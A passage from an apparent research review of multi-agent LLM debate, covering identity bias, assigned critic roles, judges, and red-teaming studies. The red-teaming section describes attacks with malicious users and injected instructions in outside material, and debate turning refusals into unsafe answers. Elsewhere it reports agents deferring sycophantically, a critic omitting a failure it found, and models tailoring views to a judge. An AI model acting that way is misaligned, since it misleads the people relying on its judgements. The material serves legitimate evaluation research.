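A follow-up in 12 settings tested private revision directly. Its results seem to conflict with those of Bertalanič and Fortuna, largely because Li and colleagues counted ties as wrong, and three isolated agents can easily end up with three different answers. Under that scoring, agents that saw only their own previous response were 1.44 to 4.81 percentage points less accurate than debating agents. When each tie earned the accuracy of a random pick among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.62 points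 behind debate to 0.38 points ahead. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from getting the panel to settle on an answer, which a tie-breaking rule could do with less computation. The teams of ten already had such a rule, based on the agents' stated confidence.

### Groups of mixed strength

Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a debate among different models might work better. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested seven mixed groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (from strongest to weakest), on common sense, general knowledge and school maths. Two rounds of debate lowered the accuracy of the group's vote in 15 of the 21 cases.

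The worst result came from one Llama and two Mistral agents, which fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on general knowledge. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral lost 0.4 to 2.2 points, which could be due to chance on each test. Mixing models can't be the only cause of these losses, since three copies of Mistral also lost 9.2 points on general knowledge.

Agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, especially when no other agent shared their answer. But Wynn and colleagues did not test agents revising alone, so some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the other agents. The researchers also told agents in the debate prompt to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", which may have encouraged them to defer.

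The team then tried to give agents a stronger incentive to be right, with instructions that promised a fixed payoff for every correct answer and told each agent to maximize its total. This did not significantly reduce changes from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases they became more common. An incentive to be correct does not stop an agent from following a bad argument that it has mistaken for a good one.

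Mixed groups can do better with debate than with self-correction. In a single run by Bertalanič and Fortuna, teams of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on 100 maths problems after debate and 50.0% after self-correction. Debating teams that used only one of the two models scored 39.3% and 20.7%. On MMLU-Hard, however, the same mixture scored 48.0% after debate and 54.5% after self-correction.

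### Removing the labels "yours" and "theirs"

A debate prompt usually tells each agent which answer is its own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied how much this affects how agents respond to disagreement. Most of their experiments used teams of five copies of one model, in which each agent saw one peer's answer.

They model an agent's belief as a number α for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. Suppose that the agent last answered a and its peer answered b. After reading both responses, the agent adds a weight to each:

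α′(a) = α(a) + w_self

α′(b) = α(b) + w_peer

Let Z be the total belief after this update. Conformity is the probability that the agent now gives its peer's answer, α′(b)/Z. Obstinacy is the probability that it repeats its own, α′(a)/Z. The difference between them has two parts:

Δ = [α(b) − α(a)]/Z + [w_peer − w_self]/Z

The first part reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects how it treats an answer because of whose it is. Hiding the labels should make the two weights equal, which removes the second part. The Identity Bias Coefficient is therefore the drop in Δ when the labels disappear:

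IBC = Δ(with labels) − Δ(without labels) = (w_peer − w_self)/Z

A positive value means that the agent gives its peer's answer extra weight, and a negative value means that it favours its own.

For example, an agent might start with 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in its peer's. With labels, it adds 1 unit to its own answer and 4 to its peer's, for totals of 4 and 6. It will switch with a probability of 0.6, although it initially favored its own answer, and Δ is 0.2. Without labels, it divides the same 5 units equally, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5. Δ is now −0.1, which reflects only its original belief, and the coefficient is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The calculation assumes that the agent gives the two responses the same total weight with and without labels.

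Choi and colleagues removed the labels by presenting the two responses as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" in random order. The table shows what agents did after disagreeing on professional medicine questions, first with labels and then without.

| Model | Adopted the peer's answer | Kept own answer | Identity Bias Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% → 51.2% | 19.2% → 48.8% | 0.58 |
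| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% → 49.8% | 27.4% → 47.1% | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% → 39.2% | 39.2% → 54.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% → 50.9% | 38.2% → 47.3% | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% → 40.8% | 48.6% → 47.5% | −0.02 |

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 pairings of five models with four question sets. Without labels, most models kept their own answer about as often as they switched, as copies of one model would be expected to do on average.

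These shifts are much larger than the effect of stated authorship on ratings in the study by Khullar, Chae and their colleagues. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because the anonymous version changes more than the labels. The standard version calls the agent's own response "your most recent opinion" and then asks for an updated answer "based on the following other agents' opinions", so an agent that follows this wording closely should lean towards its peer. The standard version also always puts the peer's response last, next to the instruction, while the anonymous version shuffles the order. A version that kept the labels but treated both opinions alike would show how much of the bias comes from identity.

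### Less bias at the same accuracy

Anonymity also changed which answers the agents abandoned. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B became 64.3% less likely to give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to give up a wrong answer for a peer's right one. Choi and colleagues still found accuracy largely unchanged across three models and all four sets of questions. Both percentages cover only the cases where one agent was right and the other wrong, and better judgement there would have little effect on overall accuracy if such cases are rare.

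Their model also predicts no gain on average. Suppose that an agent gives the right answer with probability p, and its peers are copies with the same p. If Z₀ is the agent's total belief before the update and W is the total weight it adds, its expected probability of being right afterwards is

(pZ₀ + pW)/(Z₀ + W) = p

The weights cancel, so on average it doesn't matter whether the agent favours itself, its peer or neither. The proof treats each response as a vote, regardless of how sound its argument is. Real agents do somewhat better than this, judging by the rise in individual accuracy that Hao and colleagues measured, but anonymity gives them no new information.

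Hiding who gave an answer could also hide useful expertise. In a test with assigned personas, hiding them made agents a third less likely to adopt an answer, whether it came from a "Doctor" or a general "Assistant". No useful expertise was lost, because the two personas were about equally accurate on medical questions and agents had not deferred to the doctor when the personas were visible. A harder test would include a peer with real extra knowledge.

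### Hiding model names in TRUST

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) applied the idea to TRUST, a system that scores political statements on their factual argument, respect for others and emotional appeal. Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, its three advocates have assigned roles (critical, balanced and charitable). Each advocate receives material from a fact-checking model and scores the statement separately. If their scores differ enough, each advocate sees the other two advocates' scores and reasoning and may revise its own. Both the fact-checker's material and the other advocates' scores are normally labeled with the name of the model that produced them.

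The experiment used 30 statements and ran each one five times in every condition. In three versions of the system, a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2) filled all three roles, and a mixed version used one of each. Dietrich adapted the coefficient to measure how far each advocate moved towards the average of the other two, and compared this movement when names were visible and when they were hidden.

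Hiding names only when advocates exchanged scores made almost no difference (between −0.018 and +0.003 points on scales from −2 to +2). When Dietrich also hid the fact-checker's name, advocates in the single-model versions moved towards each other 0.030 points less for Claude, 0.037 less for Gemini and 0.087 less for GPT. In the mixed version, they moved 0.031 points more. Dietrich concludes that the two sources of names have opposite effects, which cancel out in a partial test, and that mixed teams are more robust.

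None of these differences is statistically significant. The experiment also measured twice the condition in which all names were visible, and the two results differ by 0.062 points for Gemini and 0.037 for the mixed team, more than the supposed effect of hiding the names. Only GPT's change is clearly larger than this variation.

The advocates moved towards each other by 0.21 to 0.57 points even with every name hidden, so names account for little of the movement. Some of it may be due to chance, because an advocate that happens to give an unusually high score the first time will probably give one closer to the others' the next time, whether or not it has read their reasoning. TRUST had no condition in which advocates revised alone, and political statements have no correct score, so the experiment can't show whether moving closer together made the advocates' judgements better or worse.

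## Debaters and critics assigned to oppose

Developers can instruct some debating agents to hold out so that the group doesn't agree too easily. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight system prompts that vary how readily an agent agrees, and compared the resulting debates. At one end, a "troublemaker" must put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing, and must not change its views just to please others. An agent in the middle looks for common ground while staying generally accurate. At the other end, a "peacemaker" mainly tries to please the other agents, even if that means sacrificing factual accuracy.

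Despite its name, the troublemaker has no instruction to object and can agree whenever it judges the other agent to be right. The study therefore compares independent agents with agreeable ones, and does not test agents that oppose whatever the others say. The prompts also differ in how much they emphasize accuracy, so a group of peacemakers could do badly either because its agents yield to each other or because their instructions allow wrong answers.

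### Measuring who gives way

Yao and colleagues define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job in the debate. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to match another agent's wrong one, while a sycophantic judge repeats a confident or polished response without evaluating it.

Their main measure covers questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one of them is right. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of these that don't end well:

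DCR = (initial disagreements with a right answer that don't end in unanimous agreement on it) / (all initial disagreements with a right answer)

A second measure counts how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. GPT-5-mini also scored each agent in the debates for sycophancy from 0 to 100, based on how much the agent copied others without reasoning of its own.

The collapse rate is a poor measure of whether holding out is useful. If one agent defends the right answer to the end and the other never accepts it, the debate counts as a collapse. With a central judge, only the judge's final decision counts, so a collapse is easier to avoid. Adding a judge to a debate between two copies of Qwen3-32B cut the collapse rate on common-sense questions from 81.7% to 41.3%, but accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 86.7%.

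The sycophancy score has a similar weakness. It correlated strongly with abandoning right answers (r = 0.90), which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that agents give up right answers through superficial agreement. But some of the correlation comes from how the score is defined, because the score relies on GPT-5-mini to identify agents that changed their answers to match others, and an agent that abandons a right answer has often done that.

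### Agreeable, independent and mixed groups

The next table shows accuracy with ordinary prompts that assigned no roles. The debates lasted five rounds, and Qwen3-32B judged those that had a judge. MMLU Pro tests broad knowledge, and CommonsenseQA tests common sense. For mixed groups, the single-model column gives the accuracy of the better of the two models.

| Debaters | MMLU Pro: single model | No judge | Judge | CommonsenseQA: single model | No judge | Judge |
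|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 85.0% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| One of each | 66.5% | 65.8% | 72.3% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 72.8% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 74.2% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Without a judge, pairs did no better than a single model on MMLU Pro and did worse on CommonsenseQA. Groups of three did better, but a simple vote among three independent answers might have gained as much.

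Yao and colleagues then tried every combination of roles in debates without a judge. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored between 81.98% and 83.87%, scoring lowest when both were peacemakers. Without assigned roles they scored 83.62%, so the best combination gained a quarter of a point, or about three questions. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored between 78.95% and 82.06%, compared with 81.00% without roles, and scored highest when both were troublemakers. A single Qwen model scored 85.50%, higher than any of these pairs.

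In a group of one Llama and two Qwen agents, the best combination mixed a peacemaker with troublemakers. The paper recommends such mixtures on the grounds that some agreeableness lets an agent accept a correction. The evidence for this is thin, because the best pair of different models contained no peacemaker, and the best of 81 combinations will usually beat the default by luck even if the roles have no effect. The evidence against all-peacemaker groups is more consistent. Roles mattered more on MMLU Pro, where the best and worst combinations of Qwen and Llama differed by 5.9 points.

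Accuracy alone does not show whether the troublemakers' opposition was useful or merely persistent, because it combines how often they kept right answers under challenge with how often they kept wrong ones. The small gains over ordinary prompts suggest that any extra right answers the troublemakers kept were nearly offset by wrong answers they also kept. The roles may also have been weaker than they look, because every debater received the others' solutions "as additional advice", the same wording that may have encouraged deference in Wynn and colleagues' debates.

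Changing the judge's role made little difference. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at around 86% to 87% in the mixed groups, whether the judge's prompt required correct answers or told it to please the debaters. This is probably because the judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers, so it couldn't please both when they disagreed and had nothing to decide when they agreed. The debaters had ordinary prompts in this test, so it doesn't show whether a judge makes better use of troublemakers.

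Agents also became less willing to defend right answers as the debate went on, with sycophancy scores lowest in the first round and rising afterward. Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three exchanges. Some of the rise may come from harder questions, since a disagreement that lasts several rounds is probably about a hard one. Even so, a role assigned at the start may have less effect by the fifth round.

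### Strict judges and devil's advocates

Developers also assign opposing roles to models that grade essays, summaries and conversations, and usually test these systems by how closely their grades match people's. In *DEBATE* (2024), an early example, one agent acts as devil's advocate and criticises the other agents' arguments about a text. The system substantially outperformed earlier methods on two collections of human ratings, one of summaries and one of dialogue. Because it also used several agents and repeated exchanges, this result alone doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed.

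*Beyond Consensus* (2026) tested these factors separately. Its main system had a strict judge and a lenient judge discuss a piece of work and agree on scores. On both tasks, a single judge with neither role matched the human scores more closely than any multi-agent version.

The study used two measures of closeness. The root mean squared error is the typical size of the gap between the model's scores and the human ones:

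RMSE = √(average of (model score − human score)²)

The other measure, Spearman correlation, compares only rankings. If a strict judge took one point off every essay, that would change its error but not its ranking. The single judge had lower error and ranked the work more as people did, so a harsher scale alone does not explain why the multi-agent versions did worse.

The researchers removed or changed one ingredient at a time:

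- **Roles.** The strict prompt alone pushed scores well below the human ones. Judges that discussed the work over several rounds without opposed roles came closer to people than judges that had them.
- **Shared scores.** Hiding the judges' scores from each other widened the gap between them but did not bring the result closer to the human scores.
- **Models.** Giving the strict and lenient roles to different models changed the size of the error, but no pairing beat the best single judge.

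Opposed roles were therefore a more consistent cause of the damage than the discussion or the exchange of scores. A strict judge and a lenient one cancel out only if their prompts shift the scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, and nothing in the wording of the prompts guarantees that.

The difference from *DEBATE* may lie in the critical agent's role. A devil's advocate attacks arguments that other agents can then defend, while a strict judge applies its strictness directly to the score. *MADRAG* (2026), an essay-scoring system, separates criticism from scoring. Its Skeptic may name only weaknesses and may not give a score. An Advocate argues the other side, and a judge sets the score after seeing an example essay for every possible grade. The Skeptic and Advocate never see those examples, so they can't anchor on them. The judge still has to decide how serious each weakness is,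 but the examples give it a better basis for that than an instruction to be strict.

Assigned roles can't supply missing information either. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, and had them decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The panel helped in some cases but not others. All three agents read the same evidence, so their discussion could not reveal a source none of them had.

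Discussion can spread bias. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, 2025) found that biases in judging rose sharply after the first round of debate and stayed high. A system in which one model reviewed the others' separate judgements was more resistant to these biases. Role labels also affect an agent's influence. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues) found that in 12-turn discussions among evaluators, agents labelled as experts or admired figures had more influence than those labelled as having formal authority.

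An assigned critic's confidence is a weak guide for filtering out its bad objections. *The Confident Liar* (2026) tested this in rubric scoring, with a Constructor that builds a case and an Auditor that checks it. Confidence was measured from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Using it to detect seriously flawed reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor but only 0.634 for the Auditor.

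### A critic that is free to agree

A critic can also report to a judge that is weaker than the model under review. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement as a way to train models on tasks their supervisors find hard. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second instance of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and states whether it agrees. Both argue their positions, and then a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

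The critic's instructions describe a collaborative review and do not require it to oppose. Under them, the critic loses if it either rejects a solution that the judge finds correct or misses a real fault. The baseline, called consultancy, has no critic, and the judge hears only the proposer's defence.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Performance is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how often the critic made each kind of mistake.

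| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge's gain over consultancy | Wrong solutions critic endorsed | Right solutions critic rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 53% | 4% |
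| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 37% | 16% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. Where it helped, the judge mainly accepted fewer wrong solutions. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, the share of wrong solutions rejected rose from about 39% to 67%, while the share of right ones rejected stayed at about 5%. d′ rose from roughly 1.4 to 2.1, which means the judge got better at telling wrong solutions from right ones rather than just rejecting more of both.

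Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for this benefit. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does without a critique, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the two that did not. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but another experiment supports the first condition. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge, the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge could find most of the faults itself, so the earlier gain came largely from the critic's greater ability.

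In the gpt-oss pairing, adding a critic led the judge to do less checking of its own. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of the transcripts and found independent checking in 82% of the judge's correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. In one case, the code printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input, but the judge replied incorrectly that the code handled zero as a special case and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

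Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help the judges. The original prompt warned them that the proposer's defence might be biased, required a concrete failing input before they rejected anything, and told them to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing these passages raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score by 8.2 points and halved the critic's apparent benefit, to 7.3 points. The same change lowered most of the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge began to produce badly formatted verdicts.

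Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement rarely changed the verdict. In the three pairings that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the debate. In the two Qwen pairings where it was tested, a second proposer arguing for its own solution was not an adequate substitute for the critic.

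### Accepting the proposer's frame

All five critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they rejected right ones, most of them by a wide margin. Their criterion c lies between about 0.3 and 1.0, whereas the security reviewers in Shahriar and colleagues' study had values well below zero. The instructions may explain some of this reluctance to reject, since they specifically warn the critic about rejecting sound work. Shared errors probably contribute too, because the critic is the same model as the proposer.

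Elasky and colleagues found a more specific failure, which they call frame inheritance. The critic adopts the proposer's rule, or its account of what the program should do, and checks the solution against that instead of the original problem. Claude Opus reviewed endorsements of wrong solutions and labeled 85% to 100% of them as frame inheritance. No person verified these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a programming task shows the failure clearly.

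The task gives a number of points, n, and a target, s. The program must arrange the points in a tree so that the sizes of all its branches add up to s, or answer "No" if that is impossible. Each point starts a branch that includes everything below it. The total is smallest when every other point attaches directly to the root. The root's branch then has size n and the other n − 1 branches have size 1, for a total of 2n − 1. The proposer's program wrongly used n as the minimum, so it rejected only targets below n or above the true maximum.

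The critic, Qwen3.5-122B, tested five inputs. One was n = 2 and s = 2, which should produce "No" because the only tree with two points has a total of 3. The critic wrote that the expected answer was "Yes" because 2 lies between the program's own limits, and then recorded that the program had passed. Choosing its own test case did not help, because it used the proposer's faulty check to decide the expected answer.

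While preparing its speech, the critic recalculated the minimum and found that the program might fail on this input. But its instructions did not allow it to change its position, so it defended the program "for valid inputs" and left the possible failure out of its speech. Although this critic had chosen its position freely, it behaved like an advocate once it was committed.

The judge rejected the program after testing n = 3 and s = 3, for which the program printed a tree with a total of 5. Elasky and colleagues present the case as a success for the critic, but the critic's official position was that the program was correct. The critic may still have helped by accident, because the proposer's next speech answered "boundary condition concerns" that appear only in the critic's preparatory reasoning. The other participants may therefore have been able to read that reasoning.

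A demand for proof can also make a critic drop a correct objection. In one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into a second corner of the output, which didn't happen in a similar example. It dropped the objection because it couldn't produce a corrected grid, and endorsed a solution with 165 wrong cells out of 400. The judge checked the objection, found that the examples never contained a second copy, and rejected the solution. Qiu and Gill's rule that a critic must cite evidence carries the same risk, although it let the critic record a doubt and required the reviewer to answer it.

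Judges also adopt frames from the proposer or critic. In 35% to 70% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong program, the judge had run only the test cases that the proposer or critic had published. Elasky and colleagues suggest that judges should compare the two frames before deciding, and that developers should reward critics for checks that could prove a solution wrong. But checks can also be wrong. When code critics rejected a correct program, they had usually traced it incorrectly, such as by forgetting a line that updated a counter.

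### Arguing against the model's own view

These critics chose their positions, but a devil's advocate often has to argue for something it would not otherwise support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested how this affects a model's arguments. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 moral and other subjective questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed.

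The models then debated each other in three rounds, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In the main format both sides spoke simultaneously, and every model argued both positions. The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the chance that debater 1 wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view than when they argued against it. The same was true when a model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent.

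However, when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against, it rated the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. GPT-5-chat was not told which argument was which. The arguments against the model's own view were also slightly more likely to attack the opponent.

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to models. A simpler explanation for both results is that the side a debater believed was often the side the judge already favoured, since models from different companies share many moral views. In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever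 models were debating. A model arguing against its own view would often have been arguing against the judge's view too, and would have lost more often for that reason, despite giving more evidence, and not because it was insincere.

When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in all but one of the pairings. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found that performance on reasoning tasks depends on the order in which agents with different viewpoints speak. A critic that always speaks last may therefore win for reasons unrelated to its objections.

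Carro and colleagues' experiment used questions with no correct answers, so it can't show whether assigned dissent leads to better decisions. It does show that a model can argue well for a position it would not choose. An assigned critic's objections can therefore be strong, and when the work is sound, strong objections may be more dangerous than weak ones. A model told to find fault with a correct proof could produce a clear, well-supported but mistaken objection, and a judge that rewards clarity and evidence would have trouble dismissing it.

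Assigning a critic to oppose also makes its verdict uninformative. The Qwen3.5-122B critic was free to agree, and it rejected 73% of wrong programs and 5% of correct ones, so its disagreement multiplied the odds that a program was wrong by about 15. A critic that must always disagree rejects every program, so its disagreement leaves those odds unchanged, and only the content of its objections can help.

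Letting a critic choose its position also creates a problem, because it may choose whatever its audience wants to hear. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone likely to reject a model's view, the model often chose to defend the judge's supposed view instead. It rarely abandoned its own view without that description. A developer could avoid both problems by first asking for a free verdict in a session that doesn't reveal what the author or judge thinks, then asking for the strongest case against the work. The judge would receive both responses, with a note that the critic had been assigned to argue against the work in the second.

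## Critics in red-teaming

Red-teaming is a search for a system's failures, usually before its release. Testers give the system malicious or difficult requests and record which ones make it behave badly. A red-team critic has to explain why a test did or did not expose a fault, so that the next test can be better, whereas a reviewer of finished work only has to decide whether it contains one. A wrong explanation usually wastes only one attempt, but a false alarm in a code review can lead someone to change sound code.

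### Models that criticise one another's answers

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) had three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini) debate their answers to safety tests. The tests came from HarmBench, a collection of direct requests for harmful help, and CoSafe, which places such requests inside longer conversations. Each debate lasted three rounds and took one of three formats.

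In peer debate, all three models answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. The Socratic format adds a questioner that asks for evidence and points out assumptions and risks. In the devil–angel format, only one model answers. A "devil" must reject its answer, however good, and an "angel" must support it. The models took turns in these roles, and the researchers averaged the results.

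A safety classifier called LlamaGuard labelled the debaters' answers in every round. The table shows the share it labelled unsafe.

| Format | HarmBench | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no debate | 38.7% | 7.4% |
| Peer debate | 28.8% | 6.5% |
| Devil–angel | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Socratic | 21.0% | 4.5% |

The formats with special roles did better than peer debate, but they differed from it in other ways too. The Socratic questioner ran on GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model than the debaters. Its instructions suggested asking whether bad actors could misuse an answer, while the debaters' instructions asked for thorough, persuasive answers and didn't mention safety. A reminder about misuse might therefore have achieved some of the same improvement. The devil–angel format had one debater instead of three, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the opposing roles either.

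Debaters also had three chances to answer, compared with one in the baseline. This matters because Bertalanič and Fortuna found that their agents did better when they revised alone than when they debated. The nearest equivalent in *RedDebate* is a condition in which each model criticised and revised its own answer using a safety rule written by people. In that condition, 15.4% of answers were unsafe on HarmBench, fewer than in any of the debates, but 8.1% were unsafe on CoSafe, more than in the baseline. Adding rounds to peer debate made little difference on HarmBench, where the unsafe rate was 28.9% with three rounds, 29.6% with four and 26.4% with five.

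### Stored lessons

After any debate that contained an unsafe answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short lesson about what had gone wrong. Asad and colleagues tried several ways of using these lessons. The system could add the five most relevant ones to the debaters' context, fine-tune the debaters on them, or do both. It could also turn them into rules that blocked similar requests before a debater saw them. These are the unsafe rates on HarmBench:

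| Use of lessons | Peer debate | Socratic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 21.0% |
| Text in the context | 11.5% | 15.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Text and fine-tuning | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| Blocking rules | 3.1% | 3.6% |

Adding a Socratic questioner to peer debate lowered the unsafe rate by 7.8 points, while adding text lessons lowered it by 17.3. The questioner didn't help further once the debaters had text lessons or blocking rules, but it still helped when they were fine-tuned. Blocking rules had the lowest unsafe rates, but they prevent an answer, so those rates don't show that the debaters' judgement improved. The researchers also built the HarmBench rules from 120 HarmBench debates, so the rules may already have covered some of the blocked requests.

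Because a system that refused every request would have an unsafe rate of zero, the researchers also checked for excessive refusals. They gave the debaters with stored lessons 1,000 trivia questions, and the debaters refused at most 1.8%. But trivia is easy to recognise as harmless, so harmless requests that look dangerous would be a harder test. *MADRA* (2025), which used debate to decide whether simulated household tasks were safe, counted both the unsafe tasks its agents accepted and the safe ones they rejected. Over the first rounds, the agents rejected more of the unsafe tasks and fewer of the safe ones, so they were not just becoming stricter. Removing the critic, which gave the other agents a structured score, made the results less stable and lowered performance by about 5%.

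### Whether the classifier is right

The unsafe rates also depend on LlamaGuard. It agreed with human labels on 87% of 315 answers from the HarmBench debates, but it may do much worse on other material. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, collected human labels for 11,100 responses, most of them to requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. One version of LlamaGuard scored −0.01 against these labels on Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

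Lin and colleagues then assigned the labelling to agents in opposing roles. A critic argued that a response was unsafe, a defender challenged the critic's claims, and a judge decided. With Qwen3-14B in these roles, κ rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, then fell slightly with further rounds. Both missed violations and false alarms lower κ, so the critic and defender seem to have improved the judge's decisions rather than just making it stricter. Lin and colleagues did not test agents with the same number of turns but no opposing roles, so the gain could come partly from the extra discussion.

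### Criticism that makes answers worse

Debate sometimes turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. Llama and Phi often began with a brief refusal, then gave unsafe answers after reading other agents' contributions or responding to questions. The Socratic format caused the fewest of these changes and the devil–angel format the most, probably because the devil has to argue against refusals too.

These changes are useful to a red team because they reveal failures that a single question would miss. A developer who wants a debate to make answers safer would rather avoid them, so the two purposes may need different critics. Role labels can do far more damage than this. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a senior title to the one agent arguing for an unsafe option, and unsafe decisions rose from 0% to 86% on the same evidence.

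### Who diagnoses a failed test and who writes the next one

The tests in *RedDebate* came from fixed collections, so its critics never had to work out why a test had failed to expose a fault. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) studied this task in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They tested agents in simulated business systems, such as a telecom company's customer service. After each test, software checked the system to see whether the agent had done something forbidden. If the agent had not, a critic diagnosed what had prevented the failure, and a proposer used the diagnosis to write another test.

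Either job could go to the tested agent, in the session where it had just taken the test, or to a separate session of the same model. The table shows how often the red team eventually exposed a failure. In some tests the user was malicious, and in others the user's request was harmless but the agent found malicious instructions in outside material.

| Diagnosis | Next test | All tests | Malicious user | Malicious material |
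|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Tested agent | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Tested agent | Tested agent | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The best arrangement kept the diagnosis in the tested agent's session and moved the writing of new tests out of it. Its advantage over full separation was larger for malicious material, where more depends on what the agent read and did. An agent may complete its ordinary task without incident because it rejected the malicious instruction or because it never opened the file containing it. These cases should lead to different next tests, even though the agent's final message could be the same in both.

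Kang and colleagues checked whether the agent's context was responsible by removing its reasoning and leaving the rest of the history in place. A separate session still wrote the next test. The red team exposed fewer failures in all four comparisons:

| Tested agent | Type of test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Malicious user | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Malicious material | 31% | 17% |
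| GPT-5.1 | Malicious user | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | Malicious material | 82% | 67% |

The drops range from 6 to 17 points. Their exact size is uncertain because the paper doesn't report the number of tasks or results from repeated runs. The GPT-5.1 figures also differ from the main results for the same setup (85.5% for malicious users and 66.1% for malicious material), so this experiment may have used different tasks.

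### Context as evidence

These results count against a general rule that a critic should not see the context a model worked in. In the delivery-cost example, a reviewer can check the savings figure without the earlier argument for it, and may be misled by that argument. But a red-team critic is investigating why the agent acted as it did, and would have to guess without seeing the agent's reasoning and the material the agent read.

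The agent also doesn't have to judge whether it behaved well, because the software has already done so. This leaves less room for self-attribution bias. The agent could still be wrong about its reasons. The experiment measured whether a diagnosis led to a better test. A better test is good evidence that the diagnosis was useful, but it doesn't establish that the diagnosis was accurate.

It is less clear that the diagnosis has to come from the same session. The paper doesn't specify which parts of the record the separate critic received in the main comparison, and removing the reasoning tested the value of that information, not of staying in the session. A separate critic with the complete record might do just as well. If so, a developer would only need to save the record and give it to the critic.

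### Why a separate session wrote better tests

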